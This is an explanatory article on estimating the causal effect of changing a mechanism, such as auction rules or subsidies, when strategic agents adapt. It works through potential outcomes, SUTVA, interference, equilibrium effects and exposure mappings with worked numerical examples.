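# Estimating the causal effect of a mechanism when strategic agents adapt

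## Mechanisms, strategic agents and potential outcomes

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions into outcomes and payments. An auction's rules, for example, use the bids to determine who gets the object and who pays how much. Other mechanisms include the procedure a city uses to assign school places from parents' ranked lists and a subsidy that pays firms for each apprentice they take on. Governments, companies and online platforms often change such rules and want to know what a change would do, such as how much more a treasury would collect for radio licences under a different auction format. Estimating such effects is a problem of causal inference, the part of statistics and econometrics that deals with the effects of interventions.

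The causal effect of a mechanism is harder to estimate than most because the people under it adjust strategically to a new rule, to one another, and sometimes to the experiment itself. Methods for handling this draw on game theory, which studies how people act when their results depend on each other's choices, and on the potential-outcomes model, a way of defining causal effects that grew out of farm trials in the 1920s.

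### Two sealed-bid auctions

In a sealed-bid auction, each participant submits one bid that the others cannot see, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays her own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Companies and public bodies commonly award contracts through first-price auctions, while search engines have sold advertising space through second-price ones.

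A bidder in either auction is a strategic agent, someone who chooses an action based on the rules and on what she expects others to do. Suppose Anna wants a painting that is worth €80 to her. Under second-price rules she should bid €80, because her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. If the highest rival bid is €60, she wins and gains €20. A higher bid would gain her no more, and a bid of €50 would lose her the painting. If the highest rival bid is €90, she could win only by paying €10 more than the painting is worth to her. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) recounts William Vickrey's 1961 proof that bidding one's true value is best under these rules, whatever the rivals do. Economists call a mechanism with this property strategy-proof.

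Anna has no such safe choice under first-price rules. A bid of €80 would earn her nothing even if it won. Every euro she takes off the bid raises her gain from winning but lowers her chance of winning, and the right trade-off depends on what the others bid. If she knew that her only rival, Ben, would bid €30, she should bid a cent more. An agent's best response is the action that serves her best given what the others do.

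Usually she has to guess. Suppose she thinks Ben's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100, and that he always bids half of it. His bid is then equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €50, so a bid of b euros from Anna wins with probability b/50, and her expected gain is (80 − b) × b/50. This is zero at b = 0 and b = 80 and peaks halfway between them, at €40. The same calculation shows that, whatever her valuation, her best response to a rival who bids half is to bid half. If Ben holds the same beliefs about Anna, bidding half is his best response too. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. John Nash introduced the general concept in 1950.

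If the seller switches from first-price to second-price rules, Anna's bid doubles from €40 to €80, and Ben's also doubles if his valuation stays the same. The seller's average revenue does not change. Under second-price rules the seller collects the lower of the two valuations, which averages €33.33. Under first-price rules the higher valuation averages €66.67, and the seller collects half of it. Vickrey's revenue-equivalence theorem covers this case. An analyst who applied the new payment rule to the old first-price bids would have forecast €16.67, half the true figure, because bidders change their bids when the rules change.

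The theorem assumes that bidders are indifferent to risk, that each knows her own valuation, and that the valuations are independent draws from the same distribution. Vickrey also found that when bidders differ systematically, either format can bring in more revenue, depending on how their valuations are distributed. A seller can therefore seldom predict from theory alone how a change of format will affect revenue, and needs data.

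### Two outcomes for every unit

Jerzy Neyman's 1923 paper *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, translated from Polish as Splawa-Neyman (1990), is about comparing crop varieties on a field divided into equal plots. Neyman assumed that every plot has a yield for every variety, including the varieties not sown there. He pictured an urn for each variety, holding one ball per plot with the plot's yield of that variety written on it. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes its balls from all the others, because a plot can grow only one variety at a time.

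Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, extended this way of thinking beyond the designed experiment. In today's notation, a study has n units, numbered by i, and each unit either gets a treatment or does not. The potential outcomes of unit i are Yᵢ(1), the outcome it would have with the treatment, and Yᵢ(0), the outcome it would have without it. The effect on unit i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the average effect is the mean of these differences over all n units.

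Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same unit. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Imbens (2022), in *Causality in Econometrics*, describes it as a missing data problem. Observing the same unit again later does not solve it. In an example from Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a man leaves one headache untreated and it persists, then takes an aspirin for a later headache and it goes away. He has not observed both of his potential outcomes, because the man at each time counts as a separate unit with one outcome missing. The later headache might have gone away without the aspirin.

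### Four patients by hand

Random assignment lets us estimate the average effect of a treatment even though we can't observe its effect on any individual unit. In a hypothetical example, four people with migraine could each take a new drug for a month, and the outcome is the number of headache-free days.

| Patient | Y(1), with drug | Y(0), without drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
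| 2 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Mean | 14 | 11 | 3 |

The average effect is 3 days. An experimenter does not have this table. She gives the drug to two patients chosen at random, sees Y(1) for those two and Y(0) for the others, and subtracts one mean from the other. The six possible pairs are equally likely.

| Patients on the drug | Their mean | Mean of the others | Difference |
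|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 and 4 | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 15 | 11 | 4 |

None of the six differences equals 3, and two have the wrong sign, but their average is 18/6 = 3. Statisticians call the difference in means unbiased because its average over all possible random assignments equals the true effect.

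Let Zᵢ be 1 if unit i gets the treatment and 0 if not, and let n₁ of the n units get it. The mean of the treated group is the sum of Zᵢ × Yᵢ(1) over all units, divided by n₁. Each unit has the same chance, n₁/n, of being treated, so the expected value of the sum is n₁/n times the total of all the Yᵢ(1). Dividing by n₁ gives the average of Yᵢ(1) over all units. By the same reasoning, the expected mean of the untreated group is the average of Yᵢ(0) over all units, so the expected difference between the two group means is the average effect. The potential outcomes are fixed, and only the assignment is random. The argument doesn't require the outcomes to follow a bell curve, a requirement that Splawa-Neyman complained of finding repeatedly in the agricultural literature.

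The estimate is right on average, but a single trial with four patients can be far off. The variance of the six differences is 11, so the typical error is about 3.3 days, which is larger than the effect itself. The modern form of Neyman's formula for this variance is S²(1)/n₁ + S²(0)/n₀ − S²(τ)/n, where n₀ is the number of untreated units and the three S² terms measure how much Y(1), Y(0) and the unit effects vary from patient to patient. Here it gives 9.33 + 3.33 − 1.67 = 11. In a real trial, we can estimate the first two terms from the treated and untreated groups, but we can't estimate the last one because we never see both outcomes for the same patient. Experimenters leave it out, so their margin of error is, if anything, too wide. All three terms shrink as the number of patients grows.

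### Ignorability

The proof assumed that patients' chances of getting the drug did not depend on their potential outcomes. Suppose instead that a doctor who knows the whole table treats the two patients who gain most, patients 1 and 3. The difference in means is then always 7, more than twice the true average effect. Ding's textbook makes the same comparison with 500 simulated patients, for whom the treatment is slightly harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. The difference in means is +2.17 when a doctor treats exactly the patients who benefit, and −0.55 when a coin flip decides who is treated.

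Ignorability means that treatment assignment is independent of the potential outcomes. It holds in the migraine trial because the experimenter assigned treatment by coin flip. According to Imbens, statisticians started from random assignment, while the early econometricians started from settings where people choose what suits them, much as the knowing doctor chooses for the patients.

A weaker version of the condition lets assignment depend on characteristics the analyst observes, provided that it is as good as random among units with the same characteristics. A well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, which Ding also uses, shows how much adjusting for such characteristics can change the conclusion.

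| | Treatment 1: successes | Treatment 0: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Larger stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment 1 has a lower success rate overall but a higher one for both small and large stones, because doctors gave it mostly to the harder cases. If stone size is the only thing that influenced both the doctors' choice and the chance of success, we can estimate the treatment's effect by comparing success rates within each size and averaging the two differences, weighted by how common each size is. This gives a gain of about 5.4 percentage points, whereas the raw comparison gave a loss of about 4.6. Ding calls the assumption fundamentally untestable because we can't tell from data on stone size whether doctors also considered something that nobody recorded. Assigning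 treatments at random would make the assumption unnecessary.

### The stable unit treatment value assumption

A second assumption was already at work when the migraine table got only two columns of outcomes. With four patients there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways of handing out the drug, and in principle each patient could have a different month under each of the 16. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025) writes the outcome in that general case as Yᵢ(**x**), where **x** is the full list of who gets what. Cutting the 16 down to two takes the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, which Rubin spelled out in 1980. It has two parts:

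- A unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment and not on anyone else's. When it does depend on the treatment of others, statisticians speak of interference.
- The treatment comes in one version, or at least in no versions that differ in their effect on the outcome.

Both parts clearly hold for the migraine drug. Migraine is not infectious, so patient 1's tablet does not affect patient 2's migraines. Everyone on the drug takes the same dose from the same factory, so "with drug" means one thing. Assigning the drug by coin toss does not guarantee either part, because the toss determines who gets the treatment, while SUTVA concerns what happens once they have it. An experimenter has to argue for SUTVA from knowledge of the case. *The impact of extracurricular education on socioeconomic mobility in Japan* (2025), a study of the effects of tutoring outside school, argues that its 7,817 survey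 respondents are spread so thinly over the country that one respondent's lessons should not affect another's career. That is reasonable for effects between respondents, but it does not address effects from the many tutored pupils outside the survey.

The standard analysis of a randomised trial rests on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), as Munro, Wager and Xu (2023) point out in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium*. Under SUTVA and random assignment, the difference between the two group means estimates the average difference in outcomes between everyone taking the drug and nobody taking it.

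### When the treatment is a change of rules

We have to define what a row represents before we can write a table of potential outcomes for the auction house that is considering a move from first-price to second-price rules.

If each row is a bidder, Anna's result under the new rules depends on both her own bid and Ben's, and Ben also bids differently under the new rules. With two bidders for one painting, this dependence is too strong to ignore. If each row is an auction, the house can toss a coin for each lot to decide which rules apply. This gives plenty of rows, though the same people may take part in many of the auctions. The whole market can also be a single row. *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory* (Toulis and Parkes, 2016) takes this view. It treats a change to the rules of an entire economy of interacting agents as the treatment, and defines the effect as the difference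 between the result when all of them act under the new rules and the result when all of them act under the old. This matches the auction house's decision, since it will pick one set of rules for everyone. But it leaves a single unit with one visible potential outcome and no second group for comparison. Comparing the year before the switch with the year after runs into the aspirin problem, because the market before and the market after are two units.

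The columns are also hard to label. "Second-price rules" could mean just the text that the auctioneer reads out, or that text together with the bids people make once they understand it, which may differ from their bids on the first evening. Anna raised her bid from €40 to €80 only because she worked out what the new rule meant for her, and the seller's revenue under the new format depends on whether and when the other bidders do the same.

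## What "the effect of a mechanism" means

The auction house needs to compare its whole market under the new rules with its whole market under the old rules, each after bidders' behavior has stabilized. A test that puts some bidders under the new rules for a few weeks measures a different effect, which can even have the opposite sign.

### An estimand for a change of rules

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. For a change of rules, Toulis and Parkes define it as

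CE(t) = E[R(α₁(t; **1**)) − R(α₀(t; **0**))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the time since the experiment began.
- **1** is the assignment that puts every agent under the new rules, and **0** is the one that puts every agent under the old rules. Both are special cases of Z, the list of who is under which rules.
- α₁(t; **1**) is the share of agents choosing each possible action at time t under the new rules, when everyone is under them. α₀(t; **0**) is the same for the old rules.
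- R turns those shares into the number the designer cares about, such as revenue.
- E is the expected value, because agents' actions are partly random.

In the paper's example, agents choose between an action that earns the designer $10 and one that loses the designer $2. If 20% of agents choose the first action under the new rules, R is 0.2 × $10 − 0.8 × $2 = $0.40 per action. If only 15% would choose it under the old rules, R under those rules is 0.15 × $10 − 0.85 × $2 = −$0.20, so CE(t) is $0.40 − (−$0.20) = $0.60.

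Both terms use the same R, so the rules affect the outcome only by changing what agents do. This works when a rule change doesn't alter the value of each action to the designer. Switching from first-price to second-price rules also changes the revenue from a given set of bids, so each format would need its own R.

This definition differs from an ordinary average effect because it compares two whole-market assignments. The earlier *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* (Toulis and Parkes, 2014) asked whether the rules of a kidney exchange lead hospitals to report truthfully. It defined the effect as the average of Yᵢ(1, t) − Yᵢ(0, t), where Yᵢ is 1 if hospital i reports truthfully in round t and 0 if it does not. Each hospital then has only two potential outcomes per round, so its honesty cannot depend on the rules that other hospitals face, whereas CE(t) allows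 agents' behavior to depend on the whole assignment.

### From half the market to all of it

In an A/B test, the experimenter randomly assigns agents to the old rules (A) or the new rules (B), often half to each, and compares the groups. Neither term of CE(t) occurs in such a test, because the whole population never acts under the same rules.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Anna and Ben bid against each other in second-price auctions, and each one's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100. The house is considering a credit that takes €10 off the price its holder pays if she wins. A holder's best bid is her valuation plus €10. If only Anna has the credit, Ben wins only when his valuation exceeds hers by more than €10, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 / 2 = 40.5%.

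| Who has the credit | Anna's chance of winning | Ben's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% |
| Anna only | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

Demiroglu (2026), in *Which Policy Effects Do Causal Estimators Recover?*, writes an agent's outcome as Y(d, g), where d is the agent's own treatment and g is the share of its rivals who are treated. This notation separates three effects:

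- The direct effect, E[Y(1, g) − Y(0, g)], changes one agent's treatment and leaves the rivals' alone. Getting the credit raises Anna's chance by 9.5 points, whether or not Ben has one.
- The spillover effect, E[Y(0, g) − Y(0, 0)], is what the treatment of others does to an untreated agent. Anna's credit costs Ben 9.5 points.
- The global effect, E[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)], compares treating everyone with treating no one. It is zero here, because the credits cancel out.

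An A/B test that gives the credit to one bidder in each auction compares 59.5% with 40.5% and shows a difference of 19 points, twice the direct effect. The house would give the credit to everyone, so it needs a global effect, such as CE(t). Demiroglu uses simulated markets because real data never include the effect of treating everyone.

The same gap can arise without strategic behaviour. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes it in recommender systems. When a test gives a new algorithm to a small share of users, most of the system's data still come from users of the old one, which often biases the comparison against the new algorithm.

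### From the first weeks to settled behaviour

A test also ends at some time t₀, usually before agents have finished adapting. Toulis and Parkes use T for the time by which the economy has adapted, and call CE(T) the long-term effect. In their example, raising the reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept, might increase revenue at first but reduce it later, once bidders have changed their bids or moved to another platform.

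The analyst has to fix T in advance. If behaviour takes longer than T to settle, CE(T) reflects temporary behaviour and may mislead the designer. Toulis and Parkes use a model of how agents choose and learn to estimate CE(T) from a short test on a split population.

### Changes that agents know about and changes they do not

The definition of an effect also has to specify how everyone else responds. *What Is a Causal Effect When Firms Interact?* (2026) argues this for a policy that treats a single firm. An analyst can hold the other firms' outcomes at their earlier levels and ask what the treatment does to that firm alone. Or she can let the rivals respond, let their responses feed back to the treated firm, and compare the old and new equilibria. Both definitions are reasonable, and they generally give different numbers.

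*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws a related distinction based on what agents know when they choose their strategies, or policies. Agents know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, so their policies stay the same. To find the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then solves it, whereas for a post-policy intervention one solves the original game and then makes the change.

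Their main example is a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether he is lazy, and decides whether to hire him. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs him 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard-working one away.

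In one equilibrium of this game, every worker goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. Even a lazy worker prefers 5 − 2 = 3 to the 0 he would get without a degree. On average, the firm gains 0.5 from hiring a graduate and would lose 0.5 by turning one away. Workers get 3.5 on average.

Now suppose that the government replaces the worker's choice with a lottery that sends half of all workers to university.

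| | Firm hires graduates | Firm hires non-graduates | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | Yes | No | 3.5 |
| Lottery the firm does not know about | Yes | No | 1.75 |
| Lottery the firm knows about | Yes | Yes | 4.25 |

If the firm does not know about the lottery, it keeps its hiring rule. The half with a degree get 3.5 on average and the other half get nothing, so the overall average is 1.75. If the firm knows, its best choice is to hire everyone, because a degree no longer reveals anything about the worker. Workers without a degree then get 5, and the overall average is 4.25. The lottery therefore lowers workers' average payoff by 1.75 as a post-policy intervention and raises it by 0.75 as a pre-policy one.

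A designer about to publish new rules needs the pre-policy answer, because agents will know the rules and adapt their strategies. A short test that agents do not notice gives the post-policy answer. If the auction house from the earlier example secretly charged winners the second-highest bid for a few weeks, Anna and Ben would keep bidding half their valuations. Average revenue would drop to €16.67, and the house would wrongly conclude that second-price rules halve its revenue.

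A regulator that announces a rule is in the same position as the house. Hammond and colleagues model a proposal by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers from charging new and existing customers different prices. The model has two insurers, and insuring a customer costs them £206. Switching insurers costs a customer £38 in time and trouble, and 28% of customers never switch. Before the ban, both insurers charge new customers £206 and existing customers £244. After they adapt to the ban, one charges everyone £250 and the other charges everyone £288.

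In the model, the average customer's gain from being insured falls from £52 to about £23, whereas the regulator had expected it to rise. It falls because the insurers earn more from customers who stay than they could by competing for new ones. If the regulator also removes the cost of switching, everyone pays £224 and customers gain. The model is deliberately simple, with two firms that set prices once, so it is weak evidence about the real market, but it does show that a forecast has to let the firms choose their prices again.

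Sometimes a change to a mechanism has the same effect whether or not agents know about it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal is each prisoner's best response whatever the other does, and if both betray, each serves two years. If the two years become three, betrayal is still the best response, so the total rises from four years to six whether or not the prisoners know about the change.

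Their paper also covers changes that only some agents know about. In the original game, both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent. Suppose the authorities decide to free them both in that case but tell only Alice. Bob still betrays. Alice now thinks there are two equilibria, one in which both stay silent and one in which both betray. If she picks between them at random, the expected total sentence is 4.5 years, which is longer than the four years they would serve if neither knew. A similar problem can arise in a market test if large advertisers notice a change that small ones miss.

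### Four conditions

Under random assignment, the difference between the two groups in an A/B test estimates the long-run effect of a mechanism, CE(T), if four conditions hold:

1. Each agent's outcome depends only on its own assignment.
2. Behaviour in the test is behaviour that will last.
3. Each mechanism leads to one outcome.
4. No agent acts to sway the verdict.

The experimenter sees α₁(t₀; Z) − α₀(t₀; Z), the difference in behaviour between the two groups on the last day of the test. Toulis and Parkes note that this difference generally has to equal α₁(T; **1**) − α₀(T; **0**) for an estimate based on it to be unbiased. Each of the four conditions rules out one reason why the two could differ. If two conditions fail, the errors may cancel, but the experimenter could not tell that from the test.

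If each agent's outcome depends only on its own assignment, a bidder under the new rules behaves the same in a mixed test as she would if everyone were under them. Random assignment also makes the treated half representative of the whole population, so the experimenter can replace Z with **1** for the treated group and with **0** for the untreated group. With the bidding credit, an agent's outcome also depends on other agents' assignments, so the test finds 19 points when the global effect is zero.

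The experimenter also has to replace t₀ with T, which is possible only if behaviour in the test will last. Announcing the rules doesn't guarantee this. Anna may need several auctions to work out that she should stop bidding half her valuation under second-price rules. If she and Ben are both slow to learn and the test ends too early, the experimenter will measure the same drop to €16.67 as in a secret test.

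Even after agents have settled into stable behaviour, the same mechanism can lead to different outcomes. Spence's game has more than one equilibrium. Without the lottery, the average worker gets 5 if nobody goes to university, 4 if half of the hard-working go, and 3.5 if everybody goes. With the announced lottery he always gets 4.25, so the effect of the lottery is −0.75, +0.25 or +0.75, depending on which equilibrium it replaces. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question about a game as a set of values, one for each equilibrium. A test in a town where everyone goes to university would find a gain of 0.75, which would be the wrong forecast for a town where nobody goes, because the average worker there would lose 0.75.

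Finally, agents who know that the designer will act on the results have a reason to behave differently during the test. Suppose the auction house tests a €50 reserve price in half of its second-price auctions. Anna and Ben are the only bidders, and each has a new valuation between €0 and €100 for each lot. If both bid as usual, the reserve raises average revenue from €33.33 to €41.67 and cuts each bidder's average gain from €16.67 to €8.33.

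Anna could stay away from the test lots. She would give up €8.33 on each of them, but if the house then dropped the reserve, she would gain €8.33 on every later lot. This pays off if there are more later lots than test lots. The second-price rule is strategy-proof only for a single auction. Toulis and Parkes (2014) similarly noted that bidders who meet repeatedly have a reason to bid less than their valuations. With only Ben bidding, the test lots bring in €25 on average, compared with €33.33 for the others. The house would therefore measure a loss of €8.33 per lot from the reserve, even though the reserve would have raised revenue by €8.33 per lot if Anna had kept bidding.

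## When one agent's outcome depends on how others are treated

A randomised test measures the long-run effect of a mechanism only if each agent's outcome depends on its own assignment alone. Firms that sell in the same market break this condition even if they never deal with one another, because each firm's sales lower the price they all get. If a government subsidises only some of the firms, the others lose money, and comparing the two groups can make the effect of subsidising every firm look several times larger than it is.

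### Four firms and a subsidy

Suppose four firms sell the same product. Each decides how much to make, and the price is 100 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output. Each unit costs 20 to make. Economists call this a Cournot market. The government is considering a subsidy of 5 per unit, which would lower a firm's unit cost to 15.

A firm with output q and unit cost c makes a profit of (P − c) × q, where P is the price. Selling one more unit earns the firm P − c but lowers the price of each of the q units it already sells by 1. The firm therefore stops expanding when P − c = q, so its profit is q². In equilibrium this holds for all four firms, and adding up their outputs gives a total of Q = 4P − (the sum of their unit costs). Since Q is also 100 − P, the price is (100 + the sum of the unit costs)/5.

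Without a subsidy, the unit costs add up to 80, so the price is 36. Each firm makes 16 units and earns 256. If all four firms get the subsidy, the price is 32, and each makes 17 units and earns 289. The global effect is therefore 33 per firm. It is small because competition pushes the price down by 4, so each firm keeps only 1 of the 5 it receives per unit.

Now suppose the government tests the subsidy on two of the four firms, chosen at random. The price is 34. The two subsidised firms each make 19 units and earn 361, while the other two each make 14 and earn 196. The difference in earnings is 165, five times the global effect.

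Compared with a market without any subsidy, the subsidised firms gain 361 − 256 = 105 in profit. The other two lose 60, a spillover effect of −60. Subtracting one group's profit from the other's gives 105 − (−60) = 165, which counts the harm to the unsubsidised firms as if it were a benefit of the subsidy. Repeating the test in a thousand identical markets would not correct this error, because each would give 165.

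The table lists what a firm earns for every number of subsidised rivals.

| Subsidised rivals | Profit with the subsidy | Profit without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 256 | 144 |
| 1 | 361 | 225 | 136 |
| 2 | 324 | 196 | 128 |
| 3 | 289 | 169 | 120 |

The global effect is 33, which is 289 from the last row minus 256 from the first. The test compares 361 with 196, which also come from different rows, because a subsidised firm in the test has one subsidised rival and an unsubsidised firm has two. So the test does not measure the direct effect either. That effect is 136 for two of the four firms in the test and 128 for the other two, or 132 on average. If the government instead tossed a separate coin for each firm in a large number of markets, subsidised and unsubsidised firms would have the same number of subsidised rivals on average, and the difference between the two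 groups would be 132. This would correctly estimate the direct effect, which is four times the global effect.

Even the direct effect includes reactions by the other firms. When a single firm gets the subsidy, its three rivals each cut output from 16 units to 15, and its profit rises by 144. If the rivals had stayed at 16, the subsidized firm would have produced 18.5 units and its profit would have risen by only about 86.

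### A market of learning firms

The example assumes that firms find the equilibrium. Demiroglu simulated firms that learn by trial and error, in markets with the same demand curve and subsidy. Unit costs vary a little around 20. Each firm uses a simple form of Q-learning, keeping a score for each of 21 possible outputs. In each period it usually picks the output with the highest score, but occasionally it tries one at random. It then moves the score of the output it picked 5% of the way towards the profit it has just made.

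Each simulated market runs for 20,000 periods, and the subsidy starts after 2,500. The outcome is a firm's average profit over the last 500 periods. Because the markets are simulated, Demiroglu could run each one four times from the same starting point with the same random draws: with no subsidy, with a subsidy for some firms, with a subsidy for all, and with one firm's assignment reversed. Comparing these runs gives the true effects. The first row below is the equilibrium example, and the others are the simulated markets in which half of the firms get the subsidy.

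| Market | Direct effect | Effect on subsidised firms | Spillover effect | Effect on subsidised firms minus spillover | Global effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 firms, equilibrium | 132 | 105 | −60 | 165 | 33 |
| 4 firms, learning | 124.6 | 101.5 | −50.0 | 151.5 | 45.6 |
| 6 firms, learning | 103.4 | 75.4 | −44.0 | 119.5 | 28.6 |
| 8 firms, learning | 88.4 | 59.8 | −39.7 | 99.5 | 19.2 |

Demiroglu then applied five common estimators to the data a researcher would have, with one assignment per market:

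- The plain difference between subsidised and unsubsidised firms.
- A regression that compares firms only within the same market.
- Difference-in-differences, which compares the two groups' changes over time.
- Double machine learning, which uses flexible predictions to remove the influence of other variables before relating treatment to outcome.
- A causal forest, which averages many decision trees that each estimate the effect.

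With random assignment and half the firms subsidised in every market, all five estimates came within 1% of the effect on subsidised firms minus the spillover. They were 12% to 22% above the direct effect, and they overstated the global effect by a factor of more than three with four firms and more than five with eight. The newer methods did no better than subtraction because they adjust for differences between firms, which randomisation had already balanced.

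The gap between these estimates and the direct effect shrank as markets grew, from 22% with four firms to 13% with eight. Demiroglu suggests, but has not tested, that the gap arises because a subsidised firm has one fewer subsidised rival than an unsubsidised firm. The equilibrium example supports this, because the gap there disappears when a separate coin toss decides whether each firm is subsidised.

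Demiroglu also ran markets in which firms' costs and earlier profits affected which firms got the subsidy. The plain difference was then about 50% above the quantity it had measured under random assignment. Difference-in-differences came close to the direct effect, but it also showed an effect in almost every placebo run, where no firm received a subsidy, so its accuracy looks accidental.

None of the five can estimate the global effect unless the share of subsidised firms differs between markets. In a version of the equilibrium example with equal numbers of markets with one, two and three subsidised firms, a linear regression of profit on a firm's own subsidy and its number of subsidised rivals gives +132 for the subsidy and −33 for each subsidised rival. When every firm is subsidised, each has three subsidised rivals, so the predicted effect is 132 − 3 × 33 = 33, which equals the true effect.

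Demiroglu did the same with the learning firms. A quarter, a half or three quarters of the firms in a market got the subsidy, and double machine learning and the causal forest both included the share of subsidised rivals as a second treatment. Under random assignment, the estimates of the global effect were between 3% too low and 9% too high. When costs and earlier profits influenced assignment, the estimates were 3% to 4% too low with four firms and about 25% too low with eight.

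Eight of the twelve combinations of method and market gave estimates within 10% of the true effect, too few to confirm the hypothesis Demiroglu had written down beforehand. The method also has to extrapolate, because no market in the data had more than three quarters of its firms subsidised. In markets with twelve firms, the estimates were far too small even under random assignment, and under selective assignment they were negative although the true effect was positive. Those markets had barely settled by the end of the run, so these results are weak evidence of how the method performs in a stable market.

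It is doubtful how far the numbers apply to real firms. The simulated firms earned 1.2 to 1.8 times the equilibrium profit, and Demiroglu does not explain why. The firms have no memory of past periods, so they could not have kept prices up by punishing rivals. The equilibrium formula gives a global effect of about 33, 17 and 10 for the three market sizes, 28% to 47% below the simulated effects.

The strength of the interference also depends on how fast the firms learn. In a trial run with six firms, the spillover effect was −44.7 at the chosen learning rate and −2.7 at a rate less than half as high. Demiroglu claims results only for one stylised market with linear demand and one kind of learner. But whenever treated firms take business from the rest, the difference between treated and untreated outcomes adds the rivals' losses to the treated firms' gains.

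### One outcome for every list of assignments

Potential outcomes can describe strategic agents, even though a firm has no single profit "with the subsidy", if the analyst uses the general notation from the migraine trial. Agent i's outcome is then written as Yᵢ(**d**), where **d** lists every agent's treatment.

In the Cournot market, firm 1's profit when only firms 1 and 2 get the subsidy is Y₁(1, 1, 0, 0) = 361. Firm 3's profit under the same assignment is 196. The global effect is the average of Yᵢ(1, 1, 1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0, 0, 0) across firms. Each Yᵢ is the firm's profit in the equilibrium that follows from the assignment, so the effect can be defined even though firms adapt. If several equilibria are possible, the definition also needs a rule for which one occurs.

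Menzel (2025), in *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium*, arranges the agents' potential outcomes in a matrix with a row for each of n agents and a column for each of the 2ⁿ possible assignments. An experiment reveals only one column, which randomisation selects. With four firms, the matrix is 4 × 16, and the experiment reveals four of its 64 entries. With twenty firms, it reveals twenty of almost 21 million.

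The difficulty is therefore one of identification, meaning whether unlimited data of the available kind would determine a quantity. The global effect depends on the first and last columns, and a test on half the firms never reveals either.

This way of posing the problem also shows how much the analyst has to know. *Identification of treatment response with social interactions* (Manski, 2013) defines a person's response as a function of the treatments of the whole population. *Treatment response with social interactions* (Lazzati, 2015) explains that Manski's aim is to learn what outcomes would occur if groups received a given treatment. Most econometric work on games instead aims to estimate each player's best response to the others. A government that only wants to know what firms would earn under a general subsidy would not need the best responses if it could learn about the last column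 some other way.

### Exposure mappings

We need some assumption about which columns are alike. In the Cournot market, a firm's profit depends only on its own subsidy and the number of subsidised rivals, so eight profits are enough to fill all 64 entries. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call a function that summarises assignments in this way an exposure mapping. It takes the full list of assignments and an agent's own traits, such as its links to others, and returns the agent's exposure. The mapping is properly specified if an agent's outcome is the same under any two assignments that give the agent the same exposure. The stable unit treatment value assumption then holds with exposures in place of treatments.

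Manski calls the general condition constant treatment response and places the familiar assumptions within it. These range from assuming that only a person's own treatment matters to allowing any change in treatment across the population to matter. Intermediate assumptions allow only treatments within a person's reference group to matter, and some add that it makes no difference who in the group gets them. An outcome that depends on the number of subsidised rivals is an example of this last case.

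Researchers can sometimes choose a reference group based on how the intervention works. Menzel's example is Kremer and Miguel's experiment with deworming drugs in Kenya, which assigned whole schools to treatment and so estimated the total effect of treating a school. If the researchers had assigned individual pupils instead, the estimates would have depended on how many of their schoolmates were also treated.

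Once the mapping is fixed, Aronow and Samii use the known rules of the randomisation to compute each agent's probability of ending up in each exposure, and weight the observed outcomes by the inverse of that probability. If a coin toss decides whether each of the four firms gets the subsidy, a firm gets it along with all three rivals with probability 1/16. Each profit of 289 observed in such a market therefore counts sixteen times, for itself and for the fifteen markets where the firm had some other exposure. With data on 1,600 separate markets, an analyst would have about a hundred in which all four firms got the subsidy and another hundred in which none did, enough to estimate the global effect.

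With two of the four firms subsidised in every market, the probability is zero, so no weight can correct for it. Demiroglu summarises a general result of Manski's, that the distribution of outcomes under a policy can be identified only if every exposure that occurs under the policy has some chance of occurring in the data. Random assignment does not guarantee this when a person's outcome depends on the whole distribution of treatments, because the distribution in the experiment will rarely match the one under the policy. Manski (2010), a working paper of the same title, shows that random assignment generally has no identifying power if some people are leaders whose treatment may affect everyone's outcome. With a single leader, either everyone in the data has a treated leader or everyone has an untreated one, so there is no comparison group.

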